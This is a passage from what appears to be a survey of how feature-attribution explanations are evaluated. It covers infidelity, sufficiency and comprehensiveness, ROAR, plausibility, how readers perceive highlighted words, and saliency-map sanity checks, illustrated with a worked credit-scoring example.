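Write Δ(I) for the actual fall, F(x) − F(x − I). The infidelity E[(w · I − Δ(I))²] is a quadratic function of the weights, so it is lowest where its slope with respect to every weight is zero. Differentiating and dividing by 2 gives

E[ I ( w · I − Δ(I) ) ] = 0

Rearranged, this is E[I Iᵀ] w = E[I Δ(I)], where I Iᵀ is the square table of products of every two entries of I. If the perturbations vary in enough directions for that table's average to have an inverse, there is one solution:

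w* = ( E[I Iᵀ] )⁻¹ E[ I Δ(I) ]

Finding the weights with the lowest infidelity is ordinary linear regression without an intercept. The tester perturbs the input many times, records how far the output falls, and fits the falls to the perturbations. LIME similarly fits a linear model to perturbed copies of an input. Yeh and colleagues also write the best weights as a kind of average of Integrated Gradients over many references. This works because the fall Δ(I) equals I multiplied by the average slope of the output along the straight line from x − I to x, and Integrated Gradients accumulates this slope.

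Several familiar methods are solutions for particular perturbations:

- If the tester lowers one feature at a time by a tiny amount ε, the predicted fall is ε wᵢ and the actual fall is close to ε times the slope of the output in that feature. As ε shrinks, the best weights become the gradient. For the credit formula, extended to fractional values, the gradient at the applicant's file is (4, 4, 3, 2.5).
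- If the tester always jumps straight to the reference, only the total matters. Every complete attribution has an infidelity of zero, including one that blames the whole 9.5 on the short history.
- If the tester removes random sets of features with the weights (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ], where k is the size of the set and C(n, k) the number of sets of that size, the solution is the Shapley values.

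The Shapley formula divides by zero when k = n, so removing everything has infinite weight. In practice, this means the regression must make the attributions add up to the total fall. With four features, each single feature and each set of three has weight ¼, and each pair has weight ⅛. With the constraint on the total, the regression returns (2, 2, 3, 2.5). Without it, the regression gives the delinquency about 3.5, although removing the delinquency always lowers the score by exactly 3.

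The same thing happens in the last row of the table, where the best attribution gives the delinquency 3.4. The regression can't represent the joint effect of history and utilisation, so it reduces its total error by moving part of that effect onto features that play no part in it. An explanation can have the lowest possible infidelity and still be wrong about a feature whose effect is simple.

Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels from an image is not very meaningful, since the surrounding pixels still show what was there. They remove random squares instead, and one of their new methods is the attribution that minimises infidelity for these perturbations. Another minimises infidelity when the input is replaced by a reference with random noise added, which amounts to a looser version of completeness.

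### Sensitivity and smoothing

A person who sees an explanation for one input will often assume that it holds for similar inputs. Yeh and colleagues measure whether it does by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here Φ(x) is the explanation at x. They estimate the maximum from 50 random nearby points. Low sensitivity means little on its own, because a method that gives the same explanation for every input has a sensitivity of zero.

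Smoothing replaces an explanation by the average of the explanations of nearby inputs. The best-known version, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise. Smoothing can't raise sensitivity above the average sensitivity in the neighbourhood, but one would expect it to cost some fidelity, since it mixes in explanations of other inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that it can lower infidelity as well, provided that the explanation varies much more from one neighbouring input to the next than the model's own response does. (Their published condition on the ratio between the two, at most 1/√2, is too loose. The bound only makes sense when the ratio is below ¼.)

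An example from their appendix shows why. A function of two features, a and b, has the value 16 at (20, 11.9), where its slope is 1 in a and 0 in b. At (20, 12.1) the slopes are swapped. The gradient at (20, 11.9) implies that b is irrelevant, yet increasing b by 4, to 15.9, raises the output to 18. Averaged over a wide neighbourhood, the slopes are about 0.5 each, which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

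They then tested smoothing on 50 images from each of three collections. On handwritten digits, it cut the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Elsewhere it often changed little. For Integrated Gradients on small colour photographs, infidelity fell only from 16.03 to 15.90. Widening the neighbourhood on the digits lowered infidelity at first and then raised it, so too much smoothing did harm. The two scores can also conflict. On large photographs, the square-removal method had the lowest infidelity of any method, 0.04, but also the highest sensitivity, 1.33.

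Before computing these figures, Yeh and colleagues multiplied each explanation by the factor that gave it the lowest infidelity. With this rescaling, the single-removal values for the credit applicant would also score 0 when all four features are removed, because multiplying them by 9.5 / 13.5 makes them complete. Rescaled infidelity therefore measures only the proportions between attributions, but a reader who takes "short history: 2" as a number of points also needs their size to be right.

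### An experiment with people

Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against a human measure. They made pictures with an image of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one classifier that relied only on the image and another that relied only on the caption. Sixteen people each did eight tasks in which they saw a picture, the model's prediction and an explanation, and said which half the model was using.

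| Explanation | Infidelity | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The order is the same in both columns, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation communicates the important feature better in this setting. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because each percentage comes from only 32 answers. The top three rows can't be reliably distinguished from each other or from guessing, so the result depends on the fourth. The explanation in that row also had an advantage. It was based on perturbations that removed either the left or the right half of the picture, so its values in each half had to add up to the effect of removing that half, which is what participants had to judge. The experiment shows that low infidelity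 helps people when the tester's perturbations match the question they are answering, but not that infidelity under some other distribution of perturbations would have predicted their answers.

### Removing features and keeping them

Other scores use only which features rank highest, not the size of their attributions. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer, made two of these scores standard for rationales. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, which in *ERASER* is the probability of the predicted class.

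- Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the score after deleting the rationale. A large fall means that the model depended on those features, so higher is better.
- Sufficiency is s(x) minus the score when only the rationale remains. A small fall means that the rationale alone supports the output, so lower is better, despite the name.

Suppose the lender wants to name two reasons for the applicant's 9.5 points. Deleting short history and the delinquency leaves high utilisation and inquiries, which score 2.5, so comprehensiveness is 7. Keeping only those two reasons leaves 3 points, so sufficiency is 6.5. The other pairs follow in the same way:

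| Two reasons | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

History and delinquency are the better rationale by comprehensiveness, but delinquency and inquiries are better by sufficiency. The scores disagree because 4 points come from the joint effect of history and utilisation. Deleting either feature removes all 4 points, and keeping only one preserves none, so a rationale that includes just one of them does well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency. In a model without joint effects, the two scores would always rank rationales the same way.

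History and utilisation have the two highest single-removal values in the table, and those values had an infidelity of zero when one feature was removed at a time. But as a rationale, the same two features have the lowest comprehensiveness of any pair, because after the first is removed, removing the second changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there are a model and two explanations that the two scores rank in opposite orders.

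Deletion and insertion scores don't require a fixed rationale length. A deletion score removes features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the falls in the output. An insertion score starts from the reference, restores features in the same order and averages the outputs. Li and colleagues' inclusion score is an insertion score, and the Shapley ranking did as well as possible on it in the credit model.

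The Shapley ranking does not get the best deletion score. Removing features in its order (delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation) leaves the model's output 3, 5.5, 9.5 and 9.5 below its starting value, a total of 27.5. Removing history, delinquency, inquiries and utilisation in that order gives 4, 7, 9.5 and 9.5, a total of 30. On insertion, the second order totals only 18, against 23.5 for the Shapley ranking. A developer who tuned explanations to do well on one score would make them worse on the other.

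### Disagreement on real models

The credit model has a joint effect by design, but scores also disagree on trained networks. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed tests of reliability from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters and questionnaires give consistent results. They trained an image classifier to 86% accuracy and explained its output for 10,000 test pictures with four methods, including SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input. As a control, they added an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the classifier.

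Their main score was deletion, starting with the most relevant pixels. Gradient times input came first when deleted pixels were replaced with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP came first when they were replaced with random colours. They then deleted the least relevant pixels first, in which case a good explanation should keep the output steady for longer. The order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was now among the best.

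Tomsett and colleagues think the cause is that the deletion scores partly measured how painting over pixels changes an image. An edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those with the average colour removes little information. Painting over the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves it visible.

Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a score ranks the methods consistently from one picture to the next. On their scale, 1 means identical rankings for every picture and 0 means random ones, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Even when one method has a clearly better average over a dataset, that average is therefore little help in deciding which explanation to trust for a given picture. Tomsett and colleagues used a single small network and present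 their results as proof only that such scores can be unreliable.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on tabular data in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. They began with a logistic regression, taking each feature's coefficient times its value as the correct explanation (this assumes a reference of zero). They then shuffled the explanations of a growing share of the rows. A sound score should worsen steadily as more rows have the wrong explanation. Only one of the three scores did, an ablation score that tracks how the model's performance falls as features are perturbed in order of importance.

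One score that failed was prediction gap on important features (PGI), the average change in the output when random noise alters the k highest-ranked features. Barr and colleagues examined it further by comparing Integrated Gradients with different references on a dataset of spam emails. For k up to 11, the reference that scored best was a set of examples from the opposite class. For k from 12 to 41 it was a sample of the training data, and above that it was the median of each feature. There is no theory for choosing k. With one kind of noise, random numbers scored better than Integrated Gradients with the median as its reference. Barr and colleagues also found little agreement between the three scores across five datasets.

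*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four scores, including infidelity, on a transparent model whose correct explanations are known, and concluded that the scores are not reliable enough for real use. Tests of written explanations have the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two tests of faithfulness to explanations that language models wrote for commonsense questions. The tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model, and the average of 48% is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

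### Inputs the model has never seen

Some of this disagreement reflects different choices about what an explanation should tell its reader, and some is measurement error. Altered inputs are a major source of this error, because a photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey, or a review reduced to "like movie", is unlike anything in the training data. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms. It especially affects sufficiency, because measuring it usually means deleting most of the text.

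*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced one remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). The tester deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with deleted pixels, such images are no longer unfamiliar inputs. If the model's accuracy still falls, the deleted pixels must have carried information.

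Some well-founded methods scored poorly on ROAR. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a classifier of small photographs kept its accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients or by a version of SHAP for neural networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients did poorly, and notes that this contrasts with the axioms the method satisfies.

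These results do not show that the attributions were unfaithful, because ROAR has several blind spots:

- It is insensitive to redundancy. If a lender recorded every missed payment under two names and its model used only one of them, deleting that one would cost a retrained model nothing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features have gone.
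- The gaps can give the answer away. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue.
- It favours blurry heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version from 2026, reports that this bias persists in ROAR and in ROAD, a later variant that avoids retraining. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the model, so a test that rewards it is not measuring faithfulness alone.

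The researchers who reported the 70% result had suspected such a bias. The two methods that did best in their test produced smooth heatmaps, and when they smoothed their own method's heatmaps, its score rose to the same level.

ROAR measures whether pixels carry information that some model could use, but an applicant or a doctor needs to know what the original model used. It cannot score an individual explanation, and it takes a lot of computation because the tester must train new models for every method and every level of deletion.

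Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, keep the original model but delete words only partially. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they set some of these numbers to zero at random. The higher a word's attribution, the more of its numbers they remove when measuring comprehensiveness, and the fewer they remove when measuring sufficiency. This method also takes every word's attribution into account, whereas the usual scores treat all words in the rationale alike.

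To find out whether the soft scores were better, they used diagnosticity, a measure from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). Diagnosticity is the probability that a score ranks the more faithful of two explanations first. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, the tester compares a real attribution with random numbers and assumes the real one is more faithful. Across four text datasets and five attribution methods, soft deletion raised the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462.

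The improvement is clear, but diagnosticity is still low, given that a coin toss would reach 0.5. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, because they count against a score here and both scores treat any rise in the model's confidence as no change. Some of the attributions may also have been no better than random, and diagnosticity can't distinguish that from a weakness in the score.

Newer software has adopted the soft versions. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that applies eight attribution methods to text classifiers and scores them for faithfulness, complexity and plausibility, which it measures as agreement with words that people highlighted. In a test on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of each neuron with its activity on a reference input, had the best faithfulness scores overall.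 Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations. SHAP agreed best with the human highlights, but a developer who chose a method by faithfulness or simplicity would not have picked it.

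## Highlighted words: agreement with annotators and misreading of exact scores

When a classifier labels a film review as positive, software commonly explains the label by colouring the words that mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as the most common form of highlight explanation. Each word has a score, and a stronger colour means a higher score. Researchers can compare the coloured words with the words people would have picked, or ask readers how important the colours make each word seem. An explanation that represents the model exactly can do badly on both tests, for different reasons.

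### Scoring agreement with annotators

The benchmark *ERASER* supplies the usual plausibility scores for text, as well as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its seven datasets include film reviews, reports of medical trials and claims to check against documents. The main score compares the annotators' selection of supporting words with the explanation's by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = number of words in both selections / number of words in at least one

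A highlighted passage counts as a match if its IoU with a marked passage is above 0.5. Precision is the share of highlighted passages that match, recall is the share of marked passages that are matched, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A second score applies the same formula to single words.

Suppose a review reads "I watched it on Netflix and the acting is truly superb", and annotators marked "acting is truly superb".

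| Highlighted words | IoU | Match | F1 for single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| is truly superb | 3/4 = 0.75 | yes | 0.86 |
| truly superb | 2/4 = 0.5 | no | 0.67 |
| Netflix | 0/5 = 0 | no | 0 |

Now suppose that the classifier ignores the praise and relies only on the word "Netflix", because reviews that mentioned Netflix were mostly positive in its training data. Deleting "Netflix" lowers the predicted probability of a positive review from 0.9 to 0.5, and deleting "is truly superb" changes nothing. The explanation in the last row is correct, but it scores zero on agreement. Its comprehensiveness is 0.4, against 0 for the explanation in the first row, so the two measures rank the explanations in opposite orders. A developer who chose an explanation method by its agreement with annotators would pick the one that does not reveal the flaw. The message classifier that relied on "Posting" to recognise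 atheists would have caused the same problem.

*ERASER*'s results on real models also show the two measures disagreeing. For attributions, the benchmark lowers a cut-off from the highest number downwards and records precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting curve (AUPRC) is close to 1 if the words with the highest attributions are the ones annotators marked. One of the explanation methods used attention weights, the numbers inside a network that control how much each word feeds into the next step of the computation. These are the results for film reviews:

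| Explanation | Agreement with annotators (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The three real methods rank in opposite orders on agreement and comprehensiveness. LIME agreed with annotators hardly more than random numbers did, although removing the words it highlighted changed the output most. This reversal is common but not universal. Attention agreed best with annotators on five of the seven datasets, and LIME was the most comprehensive on six, but on two datasets LIME led on both measures.

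Agreement scores also depend on whose highlights serve as the standard. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of social media posts in which annotators had marked the words that made a post offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement on words was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese ones. The standard usually keeps only the words that a majority marked, so an explanation is penalized for including a word that one annotator had good reason to choose. In *LiTEx* (2025), two people highlighted the words that supported a given written reason. Their IoU with each other was 0.89, but their IoU with the dataset's original highlights was 0.66 and 0.71.

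Some highlights reflect the annotators' instructions. One *ERASER* dataset contains pairs of sentences, and annotators had to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When it did neither, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. An explanation that correctly shows the model relying on the first sentence would therefore score lower.

### The case against plausibility

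In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or tune explanation methods. They cite a review of 312 papers that proposed such methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common criterion. Jin and colleagues assume that the explanations are already reasonably faithful, so their objections go beyond the spurious-word problem.

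They accept that familiar features make an explanation easier to understand, but deny that understanding requires them. They give the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies and recognises a bee by the flower in the picture. A heatmap over the flower puzzles the viewer, but if a caption adds that the model used the flower, the viewer understands the model's mistake, although the reason is still implausible. Selecting explanations for plausibility would discard this one.

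They also deny that plausibility reveals how the model works. Testing an explanation's plausibility means comparing it with human reasons, while testing its faithfulness means comparing it with the model, and neither test uses the other's result. The scores can still rise together when a model relies on the words people would choose, but a tester would need to know beforehand that the model does this.

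Jin and colleagues' most serious objection concerns trust. They distinguish local trust, a person's willingness to accept one output, from global trust in the whole system. A plausible explanation raises local trust whether or not the output is right. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong output misleading, and expect people who discover such cases to lose trust in the system.

They also prove that plausibility of this kind cannot help a person and a model do better together than the better of them does alone. In a simplified version of the proof, the person is right with probability h and the model with probability m. The person accepts the model's output with probability p and otherwise decides alone. If plausibility has no connection with correctness, p is the same for right and wrong outputs, and the accuracy of the pair is

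p × m + (1 − p) × h

This is a weighted average of m and h, so it can't exceed the larger of them. If both are right 70% of the time, the pair is too, whatever p is. But suppose the person accepts 90% of the right outputs and only 40% of the wrong ones, and their own accuracy is the same in both cases. The pair is then right about 80% of the time. Explanations therefore improve joint accuracy only if they make people more willing to accept right outputs than wrong ones.

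Jin and colleagues sought evidence that plausibility affects acceptance by reanalysing an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans. The surgeons gave a first judgement, saw the model's grade with a heatmap, and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the heatmap matched their own judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because a surgeon who had already reached the same grade would find the heatmap sensible anyway. Jin and colleagues adjusted for scan difficulty, but could not separate surgeons whom the model had persuaded from those who had agreed all along.

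An experiment in *HoT* (2025) gives more direct evidence for text. The HoT method has a language model tag the facts that its written answer relies on, and software then highlights them. The highlights are the model's own tags, not attributions. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

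| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Students' accuracy when the answer was right | 84% | 79% |
| Students' accuracy when the answer was wrong | 55% | 72% |

The highlights made students faster and more willing to accept every kind of answer, especially wrong ones. By these figures, highlights improve a reader's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The results varied widely between students.

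### What can be said for plausibility

Dembinsky and colleagues found that most researchers who list the qualities of a good explanation include plausibility, because they expect it to make explanations easier to accept and interpret. Ease of acceptance is a poor reason to value plausibility, given the students who accepted wrong answers, but ease of interpretation is a better one because readers learn nothing from an explanation they can't connect with the output. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) adds that a plausible rationale can usefully suggest a possible reason or a hypothesis to test, even though it does not establish what produced a decision.

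The best defence of plausibility uses it only to choose among explanations that have already passed a test of faithfulness. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations of an output can be about equally faithful. A developer has to choose between them, and might as well choose the one whose features readers recognise.

Jin and colleagues reply that even this would give more wrong outputs a convincing explanation. In their test of 16 methods on a brain-scan classifier, the methods with higher average plausibility also gave more misleading explanations. That was nearly inevitable, since a method that makes all heatmaps look more sensible does the same for wrong outputs. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and Jin and colleagues say they had too little data to test the claim for faithful methods alone.

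A misleading explanation in their sense can also be fully faithful. If a classifier labels a sarcastic review positive because of the word "superb", highlighting "superb" is plausible and faithful. It misleads only a reader who concludes that the label is right. So the defence holds for a developer who wants to understand the model, but is weaker for a surgeon who has to decide whether to accept a grade. For the surgeon, Jin and colleagues propose measuring how strongly plausibility correlates with the correctness of the model's decisions. On the brain scans the correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

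They also concede that training a model to rely on the features people use may improve its outputs. Muscato and colleagues' results give this limited support. Two classifiers trained in different ways on annotators' highlights in the English posts had IoU-based F1 scores of 0.12 and 0.54, but both were right about 70% of the time and had a comprehensiveness of 0.42. The one that agreed better with annotators had better sufficiency.

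### How people read coloured words

Agreement scores and formal measures both treat an explanation as a list of words or numbers, but readers see coloured text. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked whether the importance people perceive in a coloured sentence differs from the scores the colours represent and, if so, what else affects their perception. They expected bias because readers might project their own reasoning onto the model, misjudge the colours, or change how they rate as they see more examples.

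In the main experiment, 50 people recruited online each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews. The researchers told them that a model had judged the sentiment of each sentence and coloured each word by its importance. Participants then rated one word per sentence, answering the question "How important (1-7) do you think the word [...] was to the model?" In fact, the scores were random and differed between participants. Words and colours therefore appeared in every combination, such as a dark full stop beside a pale "amazing", and no property of a word could predict its colour. The researchers analysed 7,442 of the 7,500 ratings after removing very long words and very slow answers.

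The difficulty in the analysis is that no rating is the correct one for a given shade of red. Schuff and colleagues therefore did not count errors. They fitted a statistical model, an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, that predicts each rating from a hidden continuous score:

hidden score = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + sentence

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, and further terms allow the factors to interact. The participant term accounts for people who rate everything high. Six cut-points turn the hidden score into a rating, so a score below −1 becomes a 1, a score between −1 and 1.31 becomes a 2, and a score above 9.22 becomes a 7. If people responded only to the colour, every other curve would be flat. A factor matters if its curve differs from a flat line by more than chance would explain.

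Colour had by far the largest effect, so people largely understood the display. Several irrelevant factors also moved the ratings:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight characters, after which the effect declined. Schuff and colleagues think the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word.
- Words in longer sentences seemed less important. A longer sentence contains more shades, which may make people hesitate to give any one word the top rating.
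- Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.
- A word seemed less important if other words in its sentence had stronger colours, even though its own colour was the same.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning seemed more important than neutral ones.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 new participants, longer sentences and a model that supposedly checked facts. A third experiment, with 60 people and English reviews, used real Integrated Gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings.

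| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Order in which people saw the sentences | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's score within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
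| Position, capital letters, grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Only word length had an effect in all three. Each participant saw ordinary colouring for only 50 sentences, so the last column has less data for it, and some of that column's negative results may be effects too small to detect.

### Two corrections

The other 100 sentences in the third experiment tested two ways to reduce the distortion. One adjusted the colours. The statistical model from the first experiment predicts how important a word will seem, given its colour s and its other properties x. Writing u for that prediction, Schuff and colleagues defined the bias as

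b = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

where x_ref is a neutral set of properties. If b is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so the procedure makes its colour paler, and if b is negative, it makes the colour stronger. Each change alters the ranks of the other words in the sentence, so the procedure goes through the sentence many times. For "Great people!", it removed 95% of the predicted bias.

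With actual readers, the adjusted colours removed the drift in ratings over the course of the experiment, but they replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. They also made weakly coloured words seem more important than before.

The other correction replaced colour with a bar for each word. Each bar had its own area, which was the same size for every word and had a fixed top and bottom. Word length then had practically no effect on ratings, which supports the idea that coloured area was the cause of the length effect. The bars did not remove the drift. Schuff and colleagues also expected the fixed top and bottom to stop people from comparing words within a sentence, but the effect of rank remained, as did most other effects.

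### Odd explanations and misread ones

Participants were asked how important they thought a word was to the model, so their ratings do not separate misjudging the colour from reading it correctly and doubting what it implied. Their comments show both. One saw a strongly coloured full stop after "Room was amazing", could not see why punctuation would matter, and gave it a 3 despite the colour. Another saw a surname in a very pale shade and guessed that the model had not used it, although a pale colour meant a small score, not zero.

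The effect of positive and negative words looks more like doubt than misperception. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people judged what would matter to them because that was easier than judging what mattered to the model. The effect of word length is more clearly misperception, since it disappeared when the display changed and the words stayed the same.

The two problems need different remedies. If a model really relies on full stops, the explanation should show this even if readers find it odd, because a more plausible explanation would hide it. If readers misperceive the scores, the same scores need a better display. Infidelity and the other formal measures take the scores themselves as input, so they cannot measure how well the scores are displayed. The adjusted colours deliberately depart from the real scores to help readers perceive those scores more accurately, and a test that took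 its numbers from the colours would count this correction as an error.

### Later studies

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using sentences from Wikipedia and 100 participants, of whom 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values. Word length, sentence order, capitalization and grammatical role affected ratings in both groups. Sentence length and rank did not affect ratings in the group that saw random scores.

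They also tested the influence of neighbouring words. In "New York", a strongly coloured "New" may make "York" seem important too. With random scores, people's ratings of a word moved towards the importance of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, and away from it if they did not. With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead. The evidence that neighbouring words have some influence is therefore stronger than the evidence for which side it comes from. Scoring phrases as units would give "New York" a single colour, but readers might misjudge phrase scores too.

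The word-length effect has appeared in five experiments, across two languages, three kinds of text and three sources of scores. The same five researchers ran all of them, so a replication by another group would add more evidence than a sixth experiment from them. Recent studies of highlighted text mostly examine whether people find the highlights useful. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports what people thought of explanations from a system that detects fake reviews. The vast majority judged word highlighting negatively, though a few valued it for quick reading, and several suggested combining it with a written explanation. Participants also tended to confuse the AI's reasoning with the review itself, and one thought that an explanation showed whether the review was good.

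In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues compared three ways of displaying a model's attention weights: background colour, text brightness and bars under the words. Five medical experts used the model to help classify 200 research abstracts each by type of study, and rated how helpful the highlighted words were from 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. Bars also came last for the other types of study and caused the most frustration. The experts rated all three displays well below the model's predicted probability, which averaged above 4. With only five participants, the exact figures mean little, but a designer who followed these preferences would choose background colour, which has the word-length distortion, over bars, which remove it.

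## Heatmaps on images: learning to predict a classifier

Unlike a coloured word, a coloured pixel has no meaning on its own. Someone looking at a heatmap over a photograph has to decide what the coloured pixels depict, perhaps an ear or the snow behind the animal, before drawing any conclusion about the classifier. A heatmap that follows the outline of the main object looks convincing, but the edge detector that Tomsett and colleagues used as a control would draw the same outline for any classifier.

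### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps (also called saliency maps) depend on the classifier they are meant to explain. They took Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and replaced the weights it had learned in training with random numbers. They did this in 17 steps, starting with the layer nearest the output, until they had replaced all the learned weights. At each step they computed heatmaps for the same images and compared them with those from the trained network.

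| Method | What the colours show | Heatmap after the weights become random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score with respect to each pixel | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Regions that raise the class score, according to the last layer that still keeps a coarse map of the image | Changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back from the output | Stays almost the same |
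| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Stays almost the same |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Slopes multiplied by the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |

In one example, a viewer of the Integrated Gradients heatmap could still make out a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions also stayed close to the original. When the researchers included the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A viewer would miss this change in a heatmap that shows only the size of the attributions.

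The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the slope by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so its attribution is zero whatever the network has learned, and the digit's shape appears in any heatmap they produce. To explain why some methods produce outlines, Adebayo and colleagues examined a network with a single layer of small filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which surrounding units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a plain area and different at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random.

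They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. Such a network can reach over 95% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the output, although the network had learned nothing general about what zeros look like. A developer using this method to look for faults would see much the same picture whether or not the network had learned the task.

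The check can rule a method out, but it can't show that a method is faithful, since a heatmap of meaningless noise computed from the weights would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier meant to be easier to interpret, reports that the classifier's heatmaps change greatly when the weights are randomised, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the heatmaps depend on the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that results also vary with how testers randomise the weights. In its experiments, every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responded to randomisation.

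### Training people to predict the classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured what people learn from heatmaps. Participants studied five images, each shown with the classifier's output and, for most participants, a heatmap. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, so they had studied 15 examples before the last test.

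The test images had no heatmaps, which could have given away the label, so participants had to apply a rule they had learned from the examples. They could still see the five latest examples during the test, so that memory would not limit their performance. Colin and colleagues gave each condition to different people, whereas Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. Nobody in Colin and colleagues' study could therefore improve just by practicing with the same images.

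Each task had eight groups. Six each saw heatmaps from a different method, one saw no heatmaps, and one saw control heatmaps from a program that marks visually striking parts of an image without using the classifier. The control tests whether any gain comes simply from paying more attention to images with colours on them. The researchers collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon's crowd-work platform and analysed the 723 who passed their screening, about 30 per group.

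The tasks differed in what participants had to discover:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier had learned from biased photographs to rely on the background instead of the animal.
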